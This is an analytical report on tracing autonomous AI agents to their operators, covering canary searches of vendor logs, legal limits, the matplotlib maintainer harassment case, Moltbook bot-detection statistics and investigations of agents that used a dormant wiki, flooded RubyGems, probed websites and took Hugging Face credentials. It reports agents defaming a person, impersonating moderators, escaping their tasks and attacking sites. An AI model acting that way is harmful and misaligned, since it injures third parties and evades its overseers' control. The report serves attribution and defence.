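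But the errors probably aren't independent. A company whose agent answers formal complaints all day could match at 15:20 and again at 16:20 for the same reason. If one in five of the 750 innocent accounts matched again, 150 would remain after the second search instead of 11. Some accounts would drop out because they were idle an hour later, and the authority could reduce repeat matches by choosing a different kind of canary the second time. A vendor could measure the overlap by searching its own logs for sets of canaries that nobody had planted and counting how often the same accounts matched.

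Adding a random string to each reply takes almost no effort. If a string reaches the model unaltered, the vendor can find it by exact match and hardly needs the semantic canaries.

### Reading a canary and writing a commit

Even an exact match shows only that a session received the text. The maintainer's reply on GitHub is public, so LX-4471-QD could also appear in the session of an agent that another contributor asked to summarise the discussion, or in a session of the maintainer's own coding assistant. A canary is more useful where only the suspect reads it, such as in a reply to an email the agent sent. GitHub could in principle show a canary only to whoever is logged in as mkade-dev.

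The agent also has to be running and reachable, so this method can't test an agent that sends one email and shuts down. Nor can anyone add a canary to what the agent read before it wrote the leap-year commit. If mkade-dev still answers comments, a canary in a new comment could identify the account behind those answers. That would be a good lead, but M. Kade might have written the commit by hand in spring and connected an agent in summer.

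For older artifacts, a vendor that still has the logs could search for the text itself. Something similar happened in 2025, in a US investigation of websites hosting child abuse material. The sites' administrator told an undercover agent what he had typed into ChatGPT and what it had answered. The government then used a warrant to ask OpenAI for the account behind those exchanges. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers false positives highly unlikely in this case because the account had to match one specific prompt and two long, specific responses.

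OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data, but according to heise online's *Precedent*, the investigators didn't depend on it, because the suspect had revealed enough about his life in the chats. The case shows that investigators can ask a vendor to trace text back to an account. Such a search would work better for a long email than for a short commit message.

The protocol does not cover an agent whose operator runs an open-weight model on his own hardware. Chocron and colleagues reply that even capable attackers use hosted models, because these are better at long tasks. They cite Anthropic's report that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. Thinkst, by contrast, expects that real attacks will almost certainly use models without guardrails. The easier way to get such a model is to modify an open-weight one, and many attackers who did so would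 have no reason to involve a vendor. The protocol does cover open-weight models that a company hosts for its customers, if the company keeps logs and agrees to search them.

### Who may ask a vendor to search

Chocron and colleagues would let only registered authorities make requests, so the maintainer would have to go through one. They want the vendor to authenticate and record each request, and to review the case before naming anyone or acting against an account. They also assume the vendor searches honestly and doesn't tell the operator about an investigation.

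Existing rules fit canary requests poorly. OpenAI's policy for government requests (2026) requires enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", but a canary request is meant to identify that account. The 2025 warrant suggests that distinctive text can be enough in practice. OpenAI requires US authorities to have a warrant or its equivalent to obtain prompts and responses. It also notifies the user before disclosing data unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional, so M. Kade could learn of the request and shut down the agent before a second injection. Anthropic likewise requires valid legal process, except in emergencies, and tells users about requests in most cases.

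OpenAI preserves data for 90 days when police ask it to, and can extend this by another 90 days. If police ask before the log expires, this gives them time to get a warrant.

Private victims have fewer options. OpenAI's policy isn't meant for people involved in lawsuits. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* predicts that US courts won't let litigants use a civil subpoena to get chat logs from an AI company, and that they would need the user's consent or a criminal warrant. If the maintainer sued an unknown operator over the abusive replies, the court might be unable to order the search that would reveal the operator's name.

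Even a warrant may be open to challenge. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled on a case in which police had asked Google which phones were near a robbed credit union. It held that obtaining the defendant's location records was a search under the Constitution, but did not decide whether the warrant was valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggests that the ruling could affect other searches of a large database for an unknown suspect, such as a demand to identify everyone who searched Google for certain words. The EFF, a digital rights group, reports that courts are beginning to find such broad demands unconstitutional.

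A canary search also starts without a named suspect. If the police search for a random string sent only to mkade-dev, they can argue that the search affects almost nobody else. That argument would be much harder to make for semantic canaries that match 750 strangers.

Governments could also use the protocol against agents that have done no harm. If someone runs an agent that criticizes officials under a pseudonym, an official could plant a canary by replying to one of its posts. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker describes a subpoena to YouTube for names and network addresses linked to six news-related accounts, some with no apparent connection to the prosecution under way. Google said it didn't comply. A vendor would need to see evidence of harm before searching for a canary, because the canary doesn't show whether the agent did anything wrong.

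A false match could harm a customer even if the vendor never identifies them to anyone. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. At that scale, an innocent customer on a list of matches might lose access with little individual review, and a small company whose product depends on the model could stop working overnight. Customers would have a fairer chance to object if the vendor told them the evidence was a canary match and had a person look at the session before suspending anything.

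A platform such as GitHub could be allowed to request a canary search that could lead only to a warning or, after review, a suspension. That could be enough to stop the abusive replies, and police would still need a warrant to learn who owns the account.

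## Telling an autonomous agent from a person behind its account

If a vendor's search finds the account behind mkade-dev's abusive replies, M. Kade can still say he never asked for them. The agent may have written them unprompted or on his instructions, or he may have typed them himself. A real dispute of this kind began in February 2026, and the target of the abuse investigated it in public.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

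Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun, opened a pull request with a small performance improvement. Shambaugh closed it because matplotlib requires every contribution to involve a person who understands the code.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) reports that the account then published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, calling him prejudiced, insecure and afraid that AI would make him worthless. The post drew on his record of contributions and on personal information from the web, and presented invented details as fact. The account later published an apology but left the attack online.

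The account presented itself as an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own machines. Willison (2026) also noticed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on its profile, which match OpenClaw's crustacean theme. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, called a heartbeat, and each time loads SOUL.md, a file that describes the agent's character. Both the operator and the agent can edit this file.

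Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave odds for each:

- The agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction, review or approval (75%).
- The operator told the agent to write it, or saw it coming and approved (20%).
- There was no agent, and a person wrote the post or got it from a chatbot by hand (5%).

Only the first would make the attack autonomous.

### How far the evidence separates the three

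Shambaugh asked his readers for statistics on the account's activity, and Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how to extract them from GitHub. With fuller data, Shambaugh found that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that period.

Nobody works at a keyboard for 59 hours without a long break, so software must have done most of the activity. But the operator could have sent the agent a message at any point. In a later interview, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh says that the attack took one or two of the 59 hours, and that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time.

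The other evidence has similar limits.

| Evidence | Was the attack ordered? | Was there an agent at all? |
|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of activity | No help, since an order takes seconds to send | Strong evidence for an agent |
| Research and two long posts in quick succession | No help | Rules out writing by hand, but not pasting from a chatbot |
| Prose typical of AI | No help | Rules out little except a human writer |
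| Different apostrophes in the operator's and the agent's posts | No help | Weak evidence for an agent |
| A combative instruction file | Some evidence that no order was needed, if the file is genuine | Some evidence for an agent, if the file is genuine |
| A comment by the agent that guidance came only after the attack | Weak evidence against an order | No help, since a person could have written it |
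| The operator's denial | Weak evidence against an order | Weak evidence for an agent |
| An apology and no further attacks | Some evidence against an operator out to cause trouble | No help |

One small clue is that the post in which the operator came forward has curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight ones. Shambaugh infers that the operator wrote in a word processor and pasted the text into the blog. The operator's post also has spelling mistakes and wanders more than the agent's. These differences suggest that the operator's post and the agent's posts had different origins, but a person could produce the same contrast by pasting some of the posts from a chatbot.

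The agent's comment about guidance is hard to rely on, because in the same comment it appeared to say that it had deployed itself.

Shambaugh also plotted the account's activity by time of day. He learned little about the agent from the plot, because much of its activity was a response to other people, and he thought the pattern mostly reflected when American users were active.

Probabilities of 75% and 20% make an unprompted attack almost four times as likely as an ordered one. The 59 hours can't account for any of that ratio, because they are equally likely under both explanations. The ratio has to come from the weaker evidence and from a judgement about how such agents usually behave.

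Some evidence counts against that judgement. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that the OpenClaw agents its researchers ran rarely used the scheduling features to act by themselves and usually asked for detailed instructions. Most actions that looked autonomous involved some human oversight, such as someone restarting a job or telling the agent to check its email. Technical problems may explain part of this. MJ Rathbun's operator, however, reported telling the agent to create and manage its own reminders for almost everything.

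### The operator's anonymous account

The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack, then came forward anonymously. The operator's statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator told it to find bugs, open pull requests, answer comments and write a blog, which the operator could read instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

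The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. However, one line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The word "not" is probably missing, since the lines around it are denials, but as written the line is an admission that the operator directed the agent's responses.

The operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. This makes an investigation harder but not necessarily hopeless. If a hosted model wrote the attack, its vendor may have received the operator's latest messages and the rest of the recent conversation. An outsider wouldn't know which vendor to ask, and would have to persuade all of them to search their records before those expired.

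The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. The file includes the line "Don't stand down", a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and an instruction to champion free speech, but no order to attack anyone. Some lines have spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like AI text. The operator didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech had entered the file.

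Shambaugh therefore splits his first explanation into two versions. The operator may have written a combative file without foreseeing the result, or the agent may have made the file more combative through its own edits. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between. Nobody ordered the attack in either version, but the operator bears more of the blame for the agent's behavior in the first. A dated history of the file could distinguish the two if it also recorded who made each edit.

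The agent also published a copy of SOUL.md, which matched the operator's except for several missing lines at the end. The match adds little evidence, because the operator could upload to the agent's blog, so both copies may have come from the same person.

### A secret key posted from the agent's account

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had to plan for impostors. He asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Claimants could remain anonymous.

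The claimant has to send the random string R7-OKAPI-193 to the person checking the claim before it appears on the agent's blog, because afterwards any bystander could copy it. If the string then appears on the blog, the test shows that the claimant could get a chosen text published from the account on that day.

Passing the test doesn't show that the claimant set up the agent or controlled it on the day of the attack. Someone who had stolen the password would also pass. The operator would pass under any of Shambaugh's three explanations, because the test doesn't check who wrote the earlier post.

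An impostor might even pass without a password, because MJ Rathbun's agent read and answered comments from strangers and could have been asked to put the string on its blog. Shambaugh could have looked for such a request on GitHub, but he wouldn't have seen one sent by private email. A harder test would be to ask the claimant to stop and restart the agent at times Shambaugh chose. Being able to stop a deployment is part of what makes someone its operator, and a stranger would struggle to persuade an agent to follow such a schedule.

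Shambaugh doesn't mention a key when he describes how the operator came forward, but the operator published their statement on the agent's blog, which shows much the same thing. After he asked them to shut the agent down, its GitHub account went quiet, which is modest evidence that they also controlled the deployment.

### Moltbook and its 1.5 million agents

Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study as evidence for a person posing as an AI. He says it estimated that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from humans posing as bots, though he notes that the figure might include people prompting real agents.

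Moltbook is a Reddit-like discussion site that opened on 28 January 2026. Only AI agents are supposed to post, but people can read the posts. Within days, its agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete. Many readers took this as showing what agents do when left alone.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts in Moltbook's unprotected database behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, or roughly 88 agents per account.

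This ratio doesn't show who wrote the posts, though it is often taken to mean that the agents were fake. Writing everything by hand would be harder for a person with 88 agents than for a person with one. The ratio mainly shows that registrations are a poor count of independent participants, since anyone could register more agents with a simple loop. Most registered agents may never have written anything. Li found only 55,932 authors in the first two weeks, fewer than 4% of the claimed total.

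The open database is a bigger problem for attribution because it exposed the agents' access keys. The news site 404 Media found that anyone could use it to post as any agent. While the database was open, a post might have come from the agent, its operator or a stranger.

### What the 54% measures

Li tried to identify human influence from the timing of posts. At the time, Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site about every four hours. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly even intervals, Li reasoned, whereas a person would prompt it whenever they felt like it. The method takes the gaps between an account's posts and computes their coefficient of variation (CoV):

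CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

Li treats an account with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, one above 1 as human-influenced, and anything in between as ambiguous. The first two accounts below fit this reasoning. The other two follow their schedules perfectly, but the formula still classifies them as human-influenced.

| Gaps between posts | Mean gap | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|
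| 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours | 4.0 hours | 0.7 hours | 0.18 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours | 4.0 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.44 |
| 18 gaps of 4 hours, then 240 of 30 minutes | 0.74 hours | 0.89 hours | 1.20 |
| 20 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours | 5.9 hours | 8.5 hours | 1.44 |

Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts that Li required, so the method leaves 82% of authors unclassified. It classified 15.3% of those accounts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as ambiguous. The 54.8% is therefore a share of the more active accounts, not of activity on the site. "Human-influenced" also includes accounts whose owners told a real agent what to post. If the method worked, the figure would be more relevant to Shambaugh's second explanation, an ordered attack, than to the third, which he cites it to support.

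### Why irregular timing is weak evidence of a person

If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). This is below 0.5 only if p is above 0.75. An agent that posts on half of its visits has a coefficient of 0.71 and counts as ambiguous, even though no person has intervened.

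Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that the scheduled interval dropped from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. Li's data run until 10 February, so an agent that followed both versions could look like the third account in the table.

The fourth account shows the effect of an outage. Li reports that Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and came back on 3 February. Any agent that posted every four hours before and after the outage would have one very long gap between posts. In describing the method, Li mentions removing gaps of under a second, but not this one.

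Li also uses the outage as the main check on the method, because the study had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-run. After the restart, operators had to log every agent in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-influenced accounts returned first. But Li writes elsewhere that scheduled agents resumed first because they needed no manual set-up, which contradicts both the conclusion and the need to log in again. Even if every agent did need a new login, its return would depend on how soon its operator noticed the outage, regardless of who wrote its posts.

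The outage may not have been complete either. Li counts 101 comments from four very active accounts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

Lewis (2026) argues in *Autoreflection* that a regular schedule can establish that an account is automated, but irregular timing is only weak evidence of a person. An agent may run early because somebody mentioned it, or miss a scheduled visit because its owner closed a laptop or ran out of credit. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers set their own Moltbook agents to run every 20 minutes, but they had to restart some sessions by hand and sometimes changed the frequency, which disturbed the agents' timing even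 though no person wrote their posts.

Looking for a shared rhythm across the site doesn't help much. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, found at most weak signs of a four-hour cycle in the first week's comments. Individual agents could still follow a four-hour cycle, because different start times would blur the overall pattern.

The best evidence that automated accounts can have irregular timing comes from Zerhoudi and colleagues, who examined posts and comments from the 100 most active accounts still running in March. Ninety-nine were irregular, with a coefficient of variation (CoV) of at least 0.7, yet their median gaps were under four minutes. The busiest account had taken 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These accounts were clearly automated, and their timing was irregular because they worked in rapid bursts and then paused.

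### What machine speed proves

Very short gaps between posts are better evidence of automation than regular intervals. Lewis describes an account called eudaemon_0 that posted two comments of more than 700 characters within a thousandth of a second of each other, too fast for anyone to have typed and submitted them by hand.

Such timing rules out live typing. Lewis goes further and says it rules out human puppeteering, meaning a person posing as the agent, but a person can prepare a hundred comments and have a script submit them at once. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) documents spam campaigns on Moltbook that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute, and notes that people can post this way through agents' accounts. Speed therefore shows that a machine submitted the posts, but not whether a model chose the words or whether a person chose the message.

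A regular posting schedule doesn't prove that an autonomous agent wrote the posts. If M. Kade writes seven posts on Sunday and sets a timer to publish one each morning, they will appear at exact intervals even though he wrote them all himself.

Timing is more useful for answering a narrower question about one account, such as whether a single person did all its work by hand. The MJ Rathbun account took no long break in 59 hours, which was enough to rule that out. That conclusion doesn't depend on how often OpenClaw wakes its agents.

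### Puzzles for machines

Moltbook has also tried a reverse CAPTCHA, which asks accounts to prove that they are AI. According to 10a Labs, an agent must solve a puzzle before it can post, but a person can solve it by hand or with a language model and then post through an agent's account. A person with a model can use it to solve any puzzle the model can solve, so passing does not show that an autonomous agent is writing the posts.

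Real agents can also fail the test. Moltbook briefly suspended eudaemon_0 for failing a challenge, despite the agent's inhuman speed, and later reinstated it. Lewis points to a possible reason, which is that the agent recommended a security design in which a separate sub-agent without passwords reads the site and passes on summaries. An agent built like that would never receive a puzzle in a form it could answer.

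On 25 February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a maths puzzle before a new post became public. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts awaiting verification rose from 28.7% to 66.8%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzle may not have caused the increase in spam, but it clearly didn't keep spammers out.

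### Proving which program holds the password

A stronger method shows outsiders which program controls an account. It relies on an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't normally read or change it. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program inside, a process called remote attestation.

Suppose M. Kade wants to prove that he doesn't write mkade-dev's posts.

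1. He publishes the agent's code and starting instructions, in a form that lets anyone build exactly the same program.
2. The processor loads the program into an enclave and computes a hash of it.
3. The program creates a pair of keys inside the enclave and keeps the private one there.
4. The processor signs a report containing the hash and the public key. Its own signing key carries a certificate from the chip's manufacturer.
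5. The program logs in to mkade-dev with the password M. Kade supplied. It then changes the password and the recovery address to ones that only it knows, ends all other sessions and cancels other apps' access.
6. A stranger builds the published code, compares its hash with the one in the report and checks the manufacturer's signature.

If all this works, M. Kade can no longer log in. The program can also sign each post with its private key, and a reader can connect that signature to the report from step 4. An ordinary signing key isn't connected to such a report, so an outsider can't tell whether a person has a copy.

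The AI company Nous Research and a project called Teleport tried this in October 2024 with the X account @tee_hee_he. Their program ran in an enclave and changed the passwords for the account and its email address, locking the developers out. They had set it to release the credentials after a fixed time, so the proof of exclusive control covers only the period before the release.

### What an enclave leaves open

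The report proves which program was running, but a reader still has to study what that program allows. If it accepts private messages from M. Kade, he can write "attack the maintainer" and the program will carry out the order. OpenClaw is built to receive messages from its operator, so an unmodified copy would allow this. M. Kade could remove the private channel, or have the program publish a signed copy of every message that arrives through it.

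An enclave wouldn't prevent an operator from influencing the agent through public messages. MJ Rathbun's agent answered comments on GitHub, so its operator could have posted a comment under another name urging it to fight back. Other people could at least see that comment. An instruction hidden in a web page or an email would be harder to notice.

The model usually runs outside the enclave. If the program calls a hosted model, it can check that it has reached the vendor's server, but M. Kade's report doesn't cover what runs there. If the code lets Kade choose any server, he could connect it to his own and type the "model's" answers himself. Running an open-weight model inside the enclave would let the report cover the model too, though a large model requires expensive hardware.

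The hash covers only the program and instructions as they were at the start. If the agent later rewrites its SOUL.md, as OpenClaw allows, the original report doesn't describe the new version. The program would have to record each edit and its source, a history that Shambaugh lacked.

Exclusive control also has exceptions. The platform can reset a password or publish from any account on its own servers. M. Kade could get back in through a login that the program failed to cancel in step 5, or through an update mechanism that accepts new code from him without producing a new report.

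Finally, the owner of the machine may be able to break the enclave. In 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted the keys used to sign such reports from recent Intel processors, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access, which M. Kade has if the computer is in his home. He could rent an enclave from a cloud company instead, but readers would then have to trust the company not to help him.

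## Investigations that traced agent activity after the fact

In several cases in 2026, investigators had to find out who ran a large group of agents that had done something unwanted. The agents had no certified identity and no enclave that outsiders could check, and most had stopped by the time anyone looked. Investigators traced four of these cases to OpenAI. In three, outside researchers worked almost entirely from public records of wiki posts, software packages and website scans. The fourth was the intrusion into Hugging Face, where the victim and OpenAI each held part of the evidence.

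### Eighteen thousand posts on a dormant wiki

In late August 2026, researchers searching the web for unauthorised agent activity found about 18,000 posts on DSE Wiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers. Nearly all the posts were made between 24 May and 22 June, while the site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. In the posts, agents asked one another for answers to timed research questions about public statistics. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues published the find on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026). They concluded that the agents appeared to be OpenAI's own, working on an internal training or testing task.

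The researchers could tell fairly easily that machines had written the posts. According to Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), they recognised agents by their superhuman speed and intense focus on technical questions. Four other clues pointed to OpenAI, though another party could have produced some of them much more easily than others.

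| Clue | What another party would have needed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Names such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26" | A keyboard | Very low |
| Edits from Microsoft's Azure cloud | An Azure account | Low |
| Visits from OpenAI-related network addresses | Access to OpenAI's network, or something on the wiki that its staff wanted to see | High to fake, lower to attract |
| A sudden stop the day after the first such visit | Control of the agents and a watch on the wiki's public visitor log, or a coincidence | High |

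About half of the agents chose names that suggested a link with OpenAI. But agents on the wiki also impersonated its moderators, so their names don't prove where they came from. An agent can also be mistaken about its origin. A model trained on ChatGPT's outputs might call itself an OpenAI model, much as Kimi K3 writes like Claude. A deliberate attempt to frame OpenAI is less plausible, because the culprit would presumably have picked a site that people read.

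ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits to the wiki came from Azure, which OpenAI frequently uses. The high share suggests that the edits had a common source, but it does little to identify that source because many other companies also use Azure.

The visits are better evidence. The wiki publicly logs visitors' network addresses. The first OpenAI-related addresses appeared on 21 June, and 33 visited on 26 June. An outsider couldn't easily fake this, because a web server sends its reply to the visitor's address, so the visitor has to be able to receive data there. However, the visits show only that people at OpenAI read the wiki, which they might also have done if somebody else's agents were using the company's name.

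The agents edited the wiki on 26 of the 30 days before 22 June, when they stopped. They returned only on 1 and 2 July. If they were going to stop that month for an unrelated reason, the chance that they would do so the day after the first visit was roughly one in thirty. But a moderator was deleting the agents' pages that week, which might also have driven them away.

All four clues would also fit if a customer had run the agents on an OpenAI model. OpenAI's staff could have noticed the abuse, looked at the wiki and suspended the customer's account, which would have stopped the posts just as suddenly. The timed questions resemble an AI company's tests more than ordinary customer work, but outside organisations also test OpenAI's models. OpenAI's account of third-party cybersecurity evaluations describes incidents in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the company Irregular,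 both of which were testing its models. As of 4 September, the public evidence made OpenAI the most likely operator of the wiki agents, but didn't rule out an outside tester.

### Matching the wiki to other sites

Volunteers began finding traces on more sites within hours of the report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Five days after the report, Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (2026) described the work of six sets of investigators. Many searched for strings of data that appeared on the wiki and elsewhere at about the same time. Others matched usernames or looked for the same obscure questions, such as ones about cancer prevalence in Iowa.

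An identical long string is strong evidence of a common source, unless people often copy it. A similar username is weaker evidence, and a shared question falls in between, since another company could test its agents on the same statistics. One investigator counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify each claim, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed that there were more than ten.

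These matches link the other sites to OpenAI only through the wiki, so if the researchers had been wrong about who ran the wiki agents, they would have been wrong about the other sites too. A match from before 4 September is also stronger evidence, because an imitator would have had to find the wiki first. After that date, anyone could download the agents' posts and paste a line from them somewhere else.

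### Ruby packages that puzzled security firms

RubyGems hosts packages for the programming language Ruby. On 11 and 12 May, it received more than 2,000 packages from what looked like a spammer's accounts. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reports that the maintainers suspended new registrations because of a "DDoS attack", a flood of traffic that can make a service unusable, and said bot accounts were pushing junk packages.

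The security company Socket examined a cluster of the packages and found that they collected council calendars and agendas from the London boroughs of Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark. Much of this material was already public, so their purpose was unclear. Socket suggested that they might be registry spam, a trial version of a self-spreading program, a scraper using RubyGems for storage, or a deliberate test of how people could abuse a package registry.

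The first junk package with "oai" in its name was publicly visible from 8 May, but the name meant little until the wiki report gave investigators something to compare it with. A week after that report, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) describes how the packages overlapped with the wiki.

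| Clue | Could another party produce it? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram rated some packages as 100% AI-generated | Easily, with any capable model | Machine origin |
| "oai" in hundreds of package names and 15 author fields | Easily, by typing it | A claimed link to OpenAI |
| A contact address, openaixyz65947@gmail.com | Easily, with a free account or an invented address | A claimed link to OpenAI |
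| 1,397 packages mention r.jina.ai, which turns web pages into text | Easily, since it is a public service | The same retrieval method as the wiki agents |
| Many packages mention example.com | Very easily, since programmers use it constantly in examples | Almost nothing by itself |
| The June packages accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents | Only with similar tasks or knowledge of the wiki | The same source as the wiki posts |

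Pangram rarely flags human prose as AI-generated, but its error rates for prose may not apply to a package made largely of code. Kitts and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't point to OpenAI.

The 49 shared files are the best evidence of a link to OpenAI, but they belong to the 83 packages uploaded on 18 June. The packages that caused the May shutdown accessed different files, mostly UK local government data. The Hacker News quotes the researchers, who argue that these files were very similar to the ones on the wiki and that the agents retrieved them in the same way. The link is therefore weaker for the May packages, which did most of the damage, than for the June ones.

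Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the overlap with the wiki more convincing than the names or the signs of AI authorship, and notes that OpenAI had by then confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. That confirmation made the overlap evidence that the June packages also came from OpenAI's agents. Without it, the shared files would still have connected the packages to the wiki agents, but the operator of both would have been uncertain.

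Willison also quotes a comment in one package that calls the code a "malicious crawler/exfil" ("exfil" means the removal of data). An investigator who read this in May could reasonably have started looking for a criminal. The comment accurately described the code, which collected council documents, but it was poor evidence of who had set the task and why.

### Website scans linked by target, tactic and timing

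The security service urlquery.net opens a submitted web address in a browser and records what happens, usually in a public report. On 23 September, the research organisation Transluce published about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) identified three sites that the agents had tried to hack while looking for data, but linked only two of the attempts to the wiki agents.

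| Activity | Date in the records | Transluce's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on Data USA, which publishes US statistics | 28 May | Linked to the wiki agents |
| Attempts on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) | 20–21 June | Linked to the wiki agents |
| Attempts on the University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | Agents, but no direct link to the wiki group |
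| Searches for theme-park and Thai government statistics | November 2025 | Weaker evidence of agents, possibly different ones |

The link rests on shared targets, tactics and timing. Many people use Data USA, so a shared target there is weak evidence of a link unless the two sets of agents were after the same unusual data. The evidence in the Australian case is more specific. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a wiki post from 21 June, the second day of the attempts on the Australian institute. In the post, an agent called ResearchHelperY asked for exact prescription data for local areas in the state of Victoria.

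The timing also helps explain why the wiki activity stopped, which the wiki alone left unclear. Thousands of requests from mid-April used the technique that connects the scans, then those requests collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. A moderator who deleted wiki pages couldn't have stopped requests to urlquery, so the simultaneous stop suggests that someone who controlled both groups of agents, or one larger group, shut them down.

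Cable and colleagues' evidence doesn't clearly connect the attempts on the New Mexico library to the activity OpenAI confirmed, so they leave the link open. The attempts took place during the same month and also involved agents looking for data, but other companies' agents look up public data too, so similar behaviour doesn't prove a common operator.

The November 2025 records are weaker evidence still. They show bursts of requests for the same sources that agents accessed later, but the methods were simpler. A person with a script or another company's agent might have made the requests. Cable and colleagues note that the whole sequence is consistent with agents learning these habits over one or more training runs, though it doesn't prove this. Using this explanation to attribute the November requests would be circular, because it assumes that the same line of agents made both the early and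 the later ones.

The latest scans date from 16 September, twelve days after the wiki report. By then, an imitator could have copied the agents' targets and methods from the published data, so the same pattern is weaker evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved in September than in May.

Public records can also be incomplete. Majid and colleagues spent 48 hours reconstructing the agents' activity from public data and found further attempts to probe websites. But records of some of the agents' methods had disappeared or were inaccessible to outsiders, so the team couldn't rule out access to sensitive data. Cable and colleagues likewise found no successful hack, but couldn't see private scans. If a site doesn't appear in these records, that is only weak evidence that agents didn't target it.

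### Two investigations meet at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion run from start to finish by an autonomous agent system. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and could reconstruct what the agents had done and which credentials they had taken. It still didn't know which model the agents used, or even whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

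OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how the company found out that it was the operator:

- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data.
- On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to unusual activity in one of its evaluations. Nothing yet connected this with Hugging Face.
- On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the intrusion.

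Hugging Face then reported two more matches from its investigation, the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which supplied software packages to the agents. Willison (2026) describes the same moment in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI asked for help revoking the credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same breach.

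None of the three matches alone would have proved that the agents were responsible. The agents had collected credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, so another thief could have found some of the same ones. They had also entered the storage account with an exposed credential, which someone else could have used. The hostname points more directly to OpenAI, but an intruder who had broken into OpenAI's network might have left it too. But an unrelated attacker would have had to match on all three, and OpenAI could also check its own records of what the agents had done.

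Hugging Face already had the hostname in its evidence and might have traced the activity to OpenAI sooner if someone had recognised it. It would still have needed OpenAI to establish whether an agent or an intruder was responsible. A canary planted in the files the agents were reading might have been quicker, provided OpenAI searched its internal test logs as well as its customers' logs.

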